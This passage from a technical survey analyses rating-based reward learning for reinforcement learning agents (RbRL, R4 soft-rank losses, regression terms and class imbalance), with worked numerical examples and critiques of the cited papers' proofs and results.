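Rose and colleagues also proposed a new formula, which uses only the distance from the midpoint:

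$$Q_i \propto e^{-k(\tilde G - m_i)^2}$$

If interval $i$ has midpoint $m_i$ and width $w_i$, then $(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1}) = (\tilde G - m_i)^2 - w_i^2/4$. The original formula is therefore the new one with an extra factor of $e^{k w_i^2/4}$, which favours wide intervals. When all intervals have the same width, the factor cancels and the two formulas are identical.

When the widths differ, the extra factor makes neighbouring classes equally likely at their boundary. Without it, they are equally likely halfway between their midpoints. In the six-trajectory example, removing the factor moves the point where "neutral" and "good" are equally likely from 0.9 to 0.8. Trajectory 5, which is graded "neutral" and falls in the neutral interval, would then be as likely to be "good" as "neutral". The intervals would still hold the right number of trajectories, but the most probable class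 would no longer always match the interval.

At $k = 0.1$, the extra factor is at most 1.025, so both formulas should train almost the same reward model. Differences between their scores therefore indicate how noisy the experiments are. Switching from the original formula to the new one changed the score from 444 to 354 on Cheetah with two classes, and from 228 to 615 on Quadruped with six. These gaps are larger than most of the gains in the sweep over $k$, so the sweep can't establish that $k = 1$ is best.

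The researchers tested different "reward boundaries" for the simulated rater, which are separate from the boundaries $B_i$ in the loss. The rater divided the range from zero to a maximum reward into equal parts, one per class, and the researchers varied this maximum from 15 to 30 on Cheetah. With two classes, a segment needed a reward of 7.5 to count as good at the lowest maximum and 15 at the highest. Over five runs, the original formula did best with a maximum of 25 for two classes and 20 for six. The new formula did best at 15 for both, and the researchers judged it more stable overall. This suggests that performance depends on how strict the rater is, even though the loss adjusts its boundaries to match the share of segments the rater puts in each class.

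They also tuned the network, and settled on two hidden layers, 5% dropout, an arctangent activation function, a learning rate of 0.0005 and the AdamW optimizer. The activation function had the most striking effect, raising the return on Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. But on the same task, also with two classes, the original formula scored 481 in the sweep over $k$ and 584 without dropout in the dropout test. These baselines vary by more than the improvement, so other settings must have differed between the experiments, or chance played a large part. They call the paper a work in progress.

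### Can the loss exclude the true reward?

A more basic objection, from Kharyal and colleagues, is that the RbRL loss pulls all the trajectories in a class towards the same return. If a rater gives the same grade to a run of four hops and a run of nine, the loss favours a reward model that gives both runs the same return. They conclude that the rater's true reward $r^*$ may not minimise the loss, even when the grades contain no errors and the network can represent $r^*$.

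Their proof incorrectly places the minimum of the loss where each return lies at either boundary of its interval or at the midpoint. The slope formula shows that the loss can generally still fall at a boundary, and that in the outer classes it keeps falling until the return reaches 0 or 1. Their counterexample is a reward that gives every trajectory in a class a return slightly above the midpoint. This can't happen in the worst class, because rescaling always sets the lowest return to 0.

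The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. With fixed boundaries, the slope of $\log Q_i$ only decreases as the return rises, so exactly one return maximizes $\log Q_i$ for each class. If $r^*$ gives different returns to two trajectories in the same class, at least one of those returns differs from the maximizing value. A reward model that gives that trajectory the maximizing return and leaves the other trajectories' returns unchanged will have a lower loss than $r^*$.

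Recomputing the boundaries doesn't make $r^*$ minimize the loss either. Suppose four trajectories have true rescaled returns of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and the rater calls the first two bad and the last two good. Changing the returns to 0, 0, 1 and 1 reduces the loss while keeping the boundary at 0.5.

How much the change reduces the loss depends on $k$. In this example, the total loss falls from 0.005 to almost nothing at $k = 30$, and from 2.14 to 1.90 at $k = 1$. With a high $k$, a return well inside its interval adds almost nothing to the loss, so differences within a class can remain after training. At the value that Rose and colleagues recommend, the loss penalises these differences much more strongly. They nevertheless describe RbRL as a method in which trajectories with the same rating can have different returns.

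The objection applies at least as much to regression, which penalises any departure from the grade. A network also can't set each trajectory's return separately, because it uses the same step rewards for all of them. This limits how close the returns within a class can get to a single value. The original RbRL method computes the class boundaries from the data and has the user choose only $k$, so the second complaint from Kharyal and colleagues, that users must specify the boundaries, doesn't apply to it.

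### Adding a regression term

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* is mistaken in its criticism of cross-entropy, but it proposes a change that could help determine the offset, which rescaling leaves undetermined. The method keeps the RbRL loss and adds a squared error between the unrescaled predicted return and a target computed from the grade. The target is $\log(1 + \alpha \sum_t c)$, where the grade $c$ is added once per step and $\alpha = 0.5$.

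For a segment of 50 steps, grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between the two lowest grades is almost five times the next one. The paper justifies the logarithm by numerical stability, because early segments come from a random policy and mostly have low grades. But the logarithm also makes most of the regression term's range separate the worst class from the rest. It fixes the offset too, since a segment in the worst class should total zero and every better segment should have a positive total, so an agent usually gets more reward by staying up.

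Two adjustable numbers, $\lambda_{cls}$ and $\lambda_{reg}$, set the balance between the classification loss $L_{CE}$ and the regression loss $L_{reg}$:

$$L = \frac{L_{CE}}{2\lambda_{cls}^2} + \log\lambda_{cls} + \frac{L_{reg}}{2\lambda_{reg}^2} + \log\lambda_{reg}$$

The paper interprets $\lambda_{cls}$ and its regression counterpart as the model's uncertainty about each part, and training adjusts them along with the network. For a given $L_{CE}$, the best value of $\lambda_{cls}^2$ is $L_{CE}$ itself, and the same holds for regression. Substituting these values reduces the total loss to $\frac{1}{2}\log L_{CE} + \frac{1}{2}\log L_{reg}$ plus a constant. Halving either loss therefore lowers the total by the same amount, and the part with the lower loss gets the larger weight. This can favor the part that is easier to fit, even if the other part describes the rater better.

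The experiments covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with two to six rating classes and ten runs per setting. A program supplied 2,000 ratings of the agent's behaviour during training. This online collection stopped early, and the policy kept learning in the simulator, for 4 million steps in all. The learning curves showed higher returns than RbRL throughout. Using only one of the two terms sometimes worked but was less reliable, and on Cartpole and Walker fixed equal weights sometimes did slightly better than learned ones.

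The paper also reports that, given a suitable number of classes, the method beat an agent trained on the environment reward in every task. This comparison favors the method because it had five chances per task, one for each number of classes, while the baseline had one.

### Using the grades to train the policy

*RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward model unchanged and uses the grades again to train the policy. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the trajectories in each class except the best, and another to the current policy's behaviour. A penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's distribution and each class's then discourages the policy from resembling the lower classes. The penalty's weight is 1 for the worst class and roughly halves with each better class, to 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

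The printed equations have two sign errors, so they don't quite move the policy away from low-rated behaviour. The policy update increases an objective that subtracts the divergence, which would make the policy more like that behaviour. The divergence formula also has the wrong sign on the term for the distance between the means. If the equations are followed as printed, the two errors cancel for the means, which move apart, but the spreads of the distributions still move closer together. The code may have the intended signs.

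The method was compared with RbRL over ten runs. Each cell lists RbRL's average return, then the return with the added penalty.

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 163, 201 | 239, 227 | 205, 183 | 235, 206 |
| Walker | 633, 724 | 606, 742 | 723, 754 | 798, 825 |
| Quadruped | 454, 420 | 308, 477 | 228, 742 | 200, 307 |

The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful. Its average and standard error, 742.05 ± 50.99, are identical to those for Walker with four classes, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake. The learning curves show a clear advantage on Quadruped with five classes, but its size is uncertain. Among the other entries, only Walker with four classes improved by at least twice the standard error of the difference. The method did slightly worse than RbRL on Quadruped with three classes,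 although Wu and colleagues write that it consistently beats RbRL on Walker and Quadruped.

In the published algorithm, people rate trajectories from the initial policy, and the reward model is complete before the main policy training begins. That order resembles offline feedback, although an untrained policy produces the trajectories and the later learning happens in a simulator. The paper doesn't state whether people or a program supplied the ratings in the experiments. The penalty needs only stored trajectories and their grades, so it could also work with a fixed dataset recorded by another system.

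## How does a reward model learn only the order of the classes?

Regression needs a number for each grade, and RbRL needs an interval. A rater who gives one clip a 3 and another a 1 may not have thought of either, but did judge the first clip to be better, and a reward model can learn from that judgement alone. The older method converts the grades into pairwise preferences. R4 instead ranks one trajectory from each class and compares the ranks with the class numbers.

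### Turning grades into pairs

Any two clips with different grades give a preference for the higher-graded clip. *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) calculated preferences from annotators' ratings of dialogues and estimated a reward function from those preferences.

The usual way to fit a reward to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, each item has a positive hidden strength, and a judge's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The probability of choosing an item is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a trajectory is $e^{\hat G_\theta(\tau)}$, the probability that $\tau_b$ beats $\tau_a$ depends only on the gap $d$ between their predicted returns:

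$$P(\tau_b \succ \tau_a) = \frac{e^{\hat G_\theta(\tau_b)}}{e^{\hat G_\theta(\tau_a)} + e^{\hat G_\theta(\tau_b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \hat G_\theta(\tau_b) - \hat G_\theta(\tau_a)$$

The loss is $-\log P$, added up over all pairs in which $\tau_b$ has the higher grade.

T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), applies this loss to demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains on pieces of the demonstrations and labels a piece of a higher-ranked one as better than a piece of a lower-ranked one. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good demonstration can contain a bad piece, but a few demonstrations yield many training pairs. *TROFI* also trains its reward model on pieces.

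Training on the order of the classes requires deciding how to treat pairs of clips with the same grade. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) faced the same decision in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, where they built a ranked list without grades. Their rater compares each new clip with clips already in the list and answers "better", "worse" or "equal", and a binary search finds the clip's place. The list becomes an ordered series of groups, like a set of rating classes. Sorting $M$ clips this way takes on the order of $M \log M$ answers, while grading them takes $M$.

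Choi and colleagues then train on every pair in the list and label two clips from the same group as a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two returns are equal. Tie labels are reasonable in their setting because the rater placed both clips by judging them equal to something in the group. But two clips with the same grade may differ a lot, and a tie label would still train the model to give them equal returns. Kharyal and colleagues object to this effect in RbRL. Leaving out same-grade pairs avoids it.

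The same researchers also tried a loss that scores a whole ranked list at once, based on the Plackett-Luce model of rankings, but the pairwise loss did better in most cases. In their main method they replaced $e^{\hat G}$ with $\hat G$ in the preference formula, which widens the differences between high rewards. The order in the data is the same under either formula, so the spacing between the returns comes from the designer's choice of formula, not from the rater.

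### One trajectory from each class

R4 skips the conversion to pairs. Each update of the reward model has five steps.

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each of the $n$ classes, and call them $\tau_0, \ldots, \tau_{n-1}$.
2. Compute their predicted returns.
3. Compute the soft rank $\hat R_\theta(\tau_i)$ of each return, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest.
4. Take the squared gap between each soft rank and the trajectory's class, and average over the draw:

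$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\hat R_\theta(\tau_i) - i\right)^2$$

5. Repeat this for 64 draws, average the losses, and adjust $\theta$.

Drawing exactly one trajectory from each class makes the class numbers the correct ranks and gives every class the same weight, however few trajectories it has. Kharyal and colleagues use 64 draws per update because, they say, a single draw can give a biased gradient. "Noisy" would be more accurate, since a random draw gives the right gradient on average. With four classes, each draw contains six pairs, so an update covers at most 384 of the 3,750 pairs of clips from different classes that are available when 100 clips are split evenly among the classes.

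Since only the order matters, the rater can change the set of classes during training. If a clip is worse than any seen so far, the rater can add a class below the lowest. The rater can also merge two classes that no longer seem different. The program then renumbers the classes from 0. In RbRL, changing the number of classes also changes the effect of the constant $k$.

If the ranks in step 3 were exact, the loss would have a simple meaning. Swapping two neighbouring classes in a draw of four costs 0.5, and swapping the worst with the best costs 4.5. In general,

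$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs } i<j \text{ in the wrong order}} (j - i)$$

With exact ranks, R4 counts the pairs in the wrong order and weights each one by the distance between its classes. These weights again treat the steps between grades as equal, but this does less harm than in regression. The weights affect which mistakes add most to the loss, and a reward model that makes no mistakes has zero loss under any weights.

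### Soft ranks as a projection

Exact ranks can't train a neural network because their gradient is zero or undefined. A small change in one return usually leaves all the ranks unchanged, and occasionally makes two of them jump. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) proposed a differentiable replacement, which R4 uses.

With three trajectories, there are six possible rankings, from (0, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 0). Plotted as points in space, they all lie in one plane, because each adds up to 3, and they form the corners of a hexagon. The general version of this shape, for any number of items, is the permutahedron, written $\mathcal{P}$ below. To get the soft ranks, divide the list of returns $\hat G$ by a regularisation strength $\varepsilon$ and find the closest point in the shape:

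$$\hat R = \arg\min_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}} \left\lVert \mu - \frac{\hat G}{\varepsilon} \right\rVert^2$$

If the closest point is a corner, the soft ranks are exact. If it lies on an edge or in the interior, they are fractions. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the projection gives:

| $\varepsilon$ | Returns divided by $\varepsilon$ | Soft ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2, 1.0, 4.5 | 1, 0, 2 |
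| 1.5 | 2.13, 0.67, 3.0 | 1.07, 0, 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.6, 0.5, 2.25 | 1.15, 0.05, 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.32, 0.1, 0.45 | 1.03, 0.81, 1.16 |

Every row of soft ranks adds up to 3, as the coordinates of any point in the hexagon must. The soft ranks that Kharyal and colleagues report for the same returns don't add up to 3, so this projection can't have produced them.

At $\varepsilon = 2$, the scaled returns sorted from high to low are 2.25, 1.6 and 0.5. Subtracting the exact ranks 2, 1 and 0 leaves differences of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.5. These differences may not increase from left to right, so the algorithm pools neighbours that break this rule and replaces them with their average. Here it pools all three at 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from each scaled return gives 1.8, 1.15 and 0.05. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the differences are 2.5, 2.2 and 1.0, which already decrease, so the algorithm pools nothing. Subtracting each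 difference from its own return then gives the exact rank. Sorting takes most of the running time, which therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of items.

Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the soft ranks approach the exact ones, and as $\varepsilon$ grows, they all approach the average rank. An extreme prediction also does less damage than under the rescaling that White and colleagues use, because a trajectory with a huge return gets the top rank and the other ranks don't depend on how huge that return is.

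Before R4, Blondel and colleagues proposed the squared rank loss as a differentiable version of Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. They tested it on 21 datasets where a linear model had to rank a set of labels, and compared it with regression, which used squared error to fit the model's raw scores to the ranks. The squared rank loss did better on 15 datasets, about the same on four and worse on two. On a housing dataset, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.77. This supports ranking over regression, though none of these models had to divide a score among the steps of a trajectory.

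### Where the gradient disappears

The case of two classes shows what the optimiser has to work with. Let $d$ be the predicted return of the better trajectory minus that of the worse one. The permutahedron is now the line segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and projecting onto it gives the better trajectory a soft rank of $0.5 + d/(2\varepsilon)$, clipped to stay between 0 and 1. Its target is 1. The worse trajectory has an error of the same size, because the two ranks add up to 1. The loss is therefore

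$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \left[\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(0.5 - \frac{d}{2\varepsilon}\right)\right]^2$$

The table compares it with the Bradley-Terry loss at $\varepsilon = 1$, the value in R4's experiments. The slope is how fast the loss falls as the gap grows.

| Gap $d$ | rMSE loss | rMSE slope | Bradley-Terry loss | Bradley-Terry slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | 1 | 0 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| -0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
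| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rMSE loss stays at zero once the better trajectory leads by $\varepsilon$, and stays at its maximum when the better trajectory trails by more than $\varepsilon$. The worst mistakes therefore produce no gradient to correct them, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients on these mistakes.

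This agrees with two general results from Blondel and colleagues. Soft ranks equal exact ranks whenever $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the smallest gap between neighbouring scores, which for two trajectories means that their scores differ by at least $\varepsilon$. Any item that the algorithm leaves unpooled has a derivative of zero. The conditions that make the ranks exact therefore also remove the gradient. Blondel and colleagues also note that a larger $\varepsilon$ makes a loss easier to optimise but moves the soft ranks away from the exact ones.

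With more classes, some or all of the trajectories in a draw can receive no gradient even though they are ranked wrongly. Suppose trajectories from classes 0, 1 and 2 have predicted returns of 5, 0 and 2. The worst trajectory, from class 0, ranks highest and the loss is 2, but the draw contributes no gradient because all the gaps between predicted returns are larger than 1.

How often this happens depends on the size of the predicted returns, and summing over many steps makes them large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average difference of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps produces a gap of about 1 between returns. Suppose an untrained network outputs about -0.1 at every step of Inverted Double Pendulum. A run that balances for 1,000 steps then has a predicted return of about -10, and one that falls after 10 steps has about -1. The network ranks the longer run lower by about 9, and training on this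 pair can't correct the order.

Training can still recover, because another draw may pair the long run with one that has a similar return, and any change to the network alters the returns of many trajectories. Kharyal and colleagues also describe a penalty on the square of the predicted rewards, which would shrink large gaps back into the range where the loss has a useful gradient, though they list its strength only for their online experiments. They varied $\varepsilon$ on Inverted Double Pendulum, and 83% of the runs with values between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy. Some of the failures may have begun on the flat part of the loss, but SAC can also fail for other reasons.

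In their classification experiment, Blondel and colleagues squashed all scores into the range from 0 to 1 before ranking them, and found that both this and tuning $\varepsilon$ were important. At $\varepsilon = 1$, squashing prevents any two scores from differing by more than $\varepsilon$. R4's offline reward models have no such limit on their outputs. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) offers a variant of the projection that is smooth everywhere, with no corners where the gradient suddenly drops. This variant can't use the same fast pooling algorithm, and its slope for pairs that are far out of order would probably still be very small.

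### What zero loss guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, minimising the loss finds exactly the rewards that agree with the grades.

- A fixed reward function $r^*$ generates the true returns.
- The classes divide the range of true returns into intervals, and every trajectory has the class that matches its return.
- The reward model is able to represent $r^*$.
- The soft ranks are exact.

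Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward models that put every pair from different classes in the right order:

$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{\hat r_\theta : c(\tau_i) < c(\tau_j) \Rightarrow \hat G_\theta(\tau_i) < \hat G_\theta(\tau_j) \text{ for all } \tau_i, \tau_j \in D\right\}$$

By Theorem 1, $\hat r_\theta \in \mathcal{R}$ if and only if $\hat r_\theta$ minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rMSE}}$. If every pair from different classes is in the right order, the ranks in any draw equal the class numbers and the loss is zero. Conversely, each such pair occurs in some draw, so if the loss is zero on every possible draw, every such pair is in the right order. The paper calls the solution set complete because it leaves out no reward that fits the grades, and minimal because it includes no reward that contradicts them.

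Theorem 2 relaxes the last assumption. Each soft rank may differ from the exact rank by up to $\delta$, as long as there are more than two classes and

$$0 \le \delta < \frac{\sqrt{2n} - 2}{n - 2}$$

The limit on $\delta$ is 0.41 for four classes and 0.37 for six. Below this limit, the reward models with a loss of at most $\delta^2$ are again exactly those in $\mathcal{R}$. A correct order has errors of at most $\delta$, so its loss is at most $\delta^2$. The mildest wrong order swaps two neighbouring classes and leaves each at least $1 - \delta$ from its target, so its loss is at least $2(1-\delta)^2/n$, which is greater than $\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is below the limit.

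No fixed $\varepsilon$ can satisfy this condition for all possible returns. If four returns are nearly equal, every soft rank is close to 1.5, so the soft ranks of the highest and lowest returns are each off by about 1.5. The theorem therefore applies only to reward models that already separate the trajectories clearly, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. To support the assumption of exact ranks, Kharyal and colleagues show the output for lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100 at $\varepsilon = 0.065$. About 94% of such lists have no two numbers closer than 0.065, so nearly all the ranks come out exact. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the value used in the experiments, 39% of lists would have no two numbers closer than $\varepsilon$.

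At any $\varepsilon$, a loss below $1/(2n)$ on a draw proves that the whole draw is in the right order. This threshold is 0.125 for four classes and 0.083 for six. It follows from the proof that soft ranks keep the order of the returns. If a trajectory has at least as high a return as one from a better class, its soft rank is at least as high too, so the squared errors of the two add up to at least 0.5.

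The true reward $r^*$ may not reach zero loss. The boundary between two classes can fall at any return, so two trajectories on either side of it may have true returns only 0.3 apart. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 1$, their loss is 0.12. Multiplying the reward by 4 widens the gap to 1.2 and reduces the loss to zero, without changing the ranking of policies by return. The solution set therefore contains a scaled-up copy of $r^*$, but not always $r^*$ itself.

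Pairwise losses have nearly the same guarantees. The number of pairs in the wrong order is zero exactly for the members of $\mathcal{R}$. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, but each pair in the wrong order adds at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, so if the total is below that, every pair is in the right order. Scaling up any member of $\mathcal{R}$ far enough brings the total below $\log 2$, provided the network's outputs have no upper limit. Kharyal and colleagues call rMSE the first rating-based objective with these guarantees. That may be true of published work, but the guarantees come from using the order, not from soft ranking.

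The more useful difference is in how the two losses treat trajectories within a class. Once rMSE is zero, it leaves their returns free to differ. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the return of a trajectory in a middle class down when comparing it with better trajectories and up when comparing it with worse ones, so for given returns in the other classes, one value minimises its loss. That value is the same for every trajectory in the class, so the loss pulls their returns together, as RbRL does, although the pull weakens as the gaps between classes grow. It is unknown whether this matters for the final policy. In their offline experiments, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and with the environment reward, but not with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs from the same ratings.

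### How many rewards fit the same order

A minimal set can still be very large. In the regression example, Hopper clip A (10 upright steps and 2 push-offs) had a grade of 2, clip C (20 and 2) a grade of 3, and clip B (20 and 4) a grade of 4. Regression found a single solution, 0.1 for an upright step and 0.5 for a push-off. The order alone requires only that A be below C and C below B. C differs from A only in having ten more upright steps, so an upright step must have a positive weight. B differs from C only in having two more push-offs, so a push-off must have a positive weight too. These are the only constraints, so the set includes a reward in which a push-off is worth a thousandth of an upright step and one in which it is worth a thousand upright steps. A robot trained on the first might stand still, while a robot trained on the second would risk a fall for every extra hop.

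If the scale stops at 3, B and C share the top grade. Regression then gives a push-off less weight than an upright step, which excludes the original weights. R4's order-based set still contains them, as the theorem guarantees. But R4 no longer compares B with C, so the set also contains rewards that punish hopping, in which the weight of a push-off can go down to minus five times the weight of an upright step.

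Larger datasets rule out more rewards, but the length shortcut, the unsettled value of survival and the ambiguity between steps can all remain in $\mathcal{R}$. The theorem also covers only trajectories in the dataset, so it guarantees nothing about new trajectories that an agent produces in a simulator.

Every member of $\mathcal{R}$ has the same loss. Once every gap between classes is at least $\varepsilon$, the gradient is zero and training stops. The solution it reaches depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture and any penalty on large rewards.

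### When the ratings contain errors

The theorems assume that every grade is correct. For noisy grades, Kharyal and colleagues give a separate argument. Treat the grade $c$ of a trajectory as random, with mean $\mu(\tau)$. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - c)^2 \mid \tau\right] = \left(\hat R - \mu(\tau)\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(c \mid \tau)$$

The reward model can't affect the variance, so the loss is lowest when the soft rank equals the average grade. If trajectories from a higher true class also have a higher average grade, the model learns the right order, even if many individual grades are wrong. For example, if a rater gives class 1 trajectories the correct grade 60% of the time, a 0 20% of the time, and a 2 20% of the time, their average grade is still exactly 1.

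Any squared error has this property, including regression. R4 has the advantage of needing only the order of the averages, so a rater who avoids the top grade does little harm. Exact ranks are whole numbers and can't equal an average of 1.3, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. Its conclusion still holds, because the exact ranking closest to a set of averages is the one that sorts them.

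A trajectory in a fixed dataset usually has only one grade, so errors in that grade don't average out unless the network averages over similar trajectories. Kharyal and colleagues say the argument also leaves out the randomness of sampling. R4 draws one trajectory for each observed grade, so the grade affects how often a trajectory appears.

Suppose 90 clips are truly bad and 10 truly good, and the rater mislabels 10% of each. The class "good" then contains nine good clips and nine bad ones, so half the clips that R4 draws as "good" are really bad. The average target is about 0.34 for a truly bad clip and 0.98 for a truly good one, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 without sampling. The order is still right, but the difference between the averages has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.64.

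With three or more classes, sampling can even reverse the order. Suppose a rater always gives one kind of clip a 1 but is torn about a second kind, giving it a 0 in 40% of cases and a 2 in 60%. The second kind has the higher average, 1.2. If the dataset has ten times as many clips graded 2 as clips graded 0, R4 draws each clip graded 0 ten times as often as each clip graded 2. The average target for the second kind then falls to 0.26, below the first kind's 1. This reversal requires a rater who swings between extremes, and it can't happen if errors only move a grade up or down by one with the same small probability.

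## What if most trajectories get the same rating?

An agent usually fails many times before it succeeds, so recordings of its training contain a lot of poor behaviour. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* reports that "bad" ratings dominate early in training. Logs from a system already in use may instead contain very few failures. People also use grades unevenly, and some participants in the user study by Kharyal and colleagues gave a particular grade to only one clip. White and colleagues list uneven classes as a limitation of RbRL and warn that long training with online feedback can worsen the imbalance.

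Suppose a rater grades 100 Hopper clips and calls 90 bad, 5 neutral and 5 good. Each grade then carries 0.57 bits of information on average, compared with 1.58 bits if the three classes were the same size. A comparison between two clips can carry a full bit, so ratings lose their usual advantage. The grades order only 925 of the 4,950 possible pairs of clips. Of these, 900 pair a bad clip with a better one and just 25 pair a neutral clip with a good one, so the reward model has only ten clips from which to learn the difference between neutral and good behaviour.

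### How the majority affects each loss

With regression, uneven classes can make a useless reward model look accurate. A model that predicts the same total for every clip does best by predicting the average grade, 0.15, which gives a mean squared error of 0.23. With three equal classes, its error would be 0.67. A model that separates the bad clips from the rest, but doesn't distinguish neutral from good, reduces the 0.23 error by 89%. Squaring the errors does give the rare clips more weight. The five good clips account for 75% of the constant model's loss because their grades are far from the average.

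A pairwise loss has less of this protection. A model that ranks all bad clips lowest and orders neutral and good clips at random gets 98.6% of the 925 pairs right.

RbRL has two further problems because it sets its class boundaries from the number of clips in each class. The first arises when training uses small batches. White and colleagues define the rescaling and the boundaries over the whole rated dataset, but Rose and colleagues describe computing both within each batch. A batch of 32 clips drawn at random with replacement contains no good clips 19% of the time ($0.95^{32}$) and lacks at least one of the two rare classes 35% of the time. About 3% of batches contain only bad clips.

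If all 32 clips in a batch are rated bad, the boundary formula is undefined, because it puts the boundary between "bad" and "neutral" halfway between the 32nd and 33rd lowest returns, and there is no 33rd return. White and colleagues give an empty class an interval of zero width, which puts both boundaries at 1. The log-odds of "bad" against either other class are then $k(1 - \tilde G)$. The clip with the highest return always has $\tilde G = 1$, so the model gives it a one-in-three chance of being bad, whatever its reward. The loss can still fall if the other 31 returns drop further below the highest one, or if the highest one rises. Unless the code treats the highest return as a constant, training on a batch of 32 bad clips can therefore increase the predicted reward of one of them.

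A small offline dataset makes this problem easy to avoid. A hundred clips of at most 200 steps contain at most 20,000 steps, so the program can compute the loss on all of them at once.

The second problem remains even then. If the predicted returns start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, the boundaries are at about 0.90 and 0.95, so "neutral" and "good" each get about a twentieth of the range. The slope formula, $k(B_{i+2} - B_i)$, gives the difference between the loss gradients for clips from two neighbouring classes with the same predicted return. With $k = 10$, this difference is about 9.5 for bad and neutral clips but only 1 for neutral and good clips. With equal intervals, both values would be 6.7. Even a clip at the top of the range would have a 43% probability of being good, 41% of being neutral and 16% of being bad.

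If training bunches the bad clips near 0, the boundaries move down and the two narrow intervals widen. Uneven classes therefore slow RbRL most at the start, before the model has learned to separate the classes.

R4 draws one clip from each class, so one of the three pairs in every draw compares a neutral clip with a good one. Only 2.7% of all ordered pairs are of this kind.

### What rebalancing costs

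There are four common remedies, shown here for the 100 Hopper clips.

| Remedy | Effect on the 90, 5 and 5 clips | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers per class | Keeps 5 clips from each class | Discards 85 ratings |
| One clip per class in each draw | In 64 draws, uses each good clip 12.8 times and each bad clip 0.7 times | Relies heavily on ten clips |
| Stratified batches | Puts about 11 clips from each class in a batch of 32 | Relies on the same ten clips and moves RbRL's boundaries |
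| Loss weights by class frequency | Counts each neutral or good clip 18 times as much as a bad one | Makes updates noisy, and batches can still lack a class |

Kharyal and colleagues used the first two together in their offline experiments with simulated ratings. They avoided the data loss because they had a large store of trajectories and knew each one's environment return.

Balancing by return isn't possible when ratings are the only feedback, because a clip's class is unknown until someone grades it. If 5% of the stored clips are good, a rater has to grade about 660 of them to find 33 good ones. Guessing which clips are good before showing them to the rater needs fewer ratings. In a log recorded while an agent was learning, later clips are usually better, so showing the rater more of them should help. The guess only affects which clips the rater sees, so a wrong guess wastes a rating but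 doesn't mislabel the clip.

For online feedback, Kharyal and colleagues use predicted return as the guess. Their program takes a third of its queries from the top 30% of the latest 50 trajectories, and the rest from the other 70%. They call this stratified sampling, though it sorts by predicted return, not grade. The correction is mild, since a trajectory in the top group is only 17% more likely to be chosen than one in the bottom group. Half the time, the program then picks the piece of the trajectory with the highest predicted return, and this step may have a larger effect.

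The other three remedies keep all 100 ratings. If the stratified batches hold equal numbers from each class, all three give a good clip 18 times the influence of a bad one. But repeating a clip adds no information. Suppose half of all clips have an irrelevant feature, such as a slight lean to the left. The chance that all five good clips have it is 1 in 32, so of 100 independent features like this, about three will appear in every good clip. The reward model may learn to reward them, and heavier weights on the good clips strengthen that tendency.

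Loss weights are the easiest remedy to add to existing code, but they can't help when a batch has no examples of a class. A random batch of 32 contains 1.6 good clips on average, but it has none 19% of the time and four or more 7% of the time, so the total weight on good clips varies a lot between updates.

Stratified batches solve that problem, but in RbRL they also move the class boundaries. With 11 clips from each class, the boundaries fall about a third and two thirds of the way up the sorted returns, which widens the intervals for the rare classes. This removes RbRL's adjustment for strict and generous raters, since the boundaries fall in the same places whether a rater calls 90 clips bad or 90 good.

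Rebalancing can also shift the learned rewards. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) discusses a reward model for language models that learns from people who may choose one of several responses or reject them all. The paper argues against resampling to even out these choices because doing so biases the scale and offset of the learned reward, citing a 1977 result by Manski and Lerman. The offset matters here because it determines whether the best response is good enough to accept.

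Regression on grades has a similar weakness when the model can't fit every grade. The constant model predicts 0.15 for every clip with ordinary sampling, but 1 with balanced sampling. For clips of 50 steps, the difference adds 0.017 to the reward for every step. In Hopper, this increase makes staying upright more attractive, even though no grade has changed. R4 uses only the order of the returns, so balanced sampling doesn't impose an offset on its rewards.

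### Mistakes in a small class

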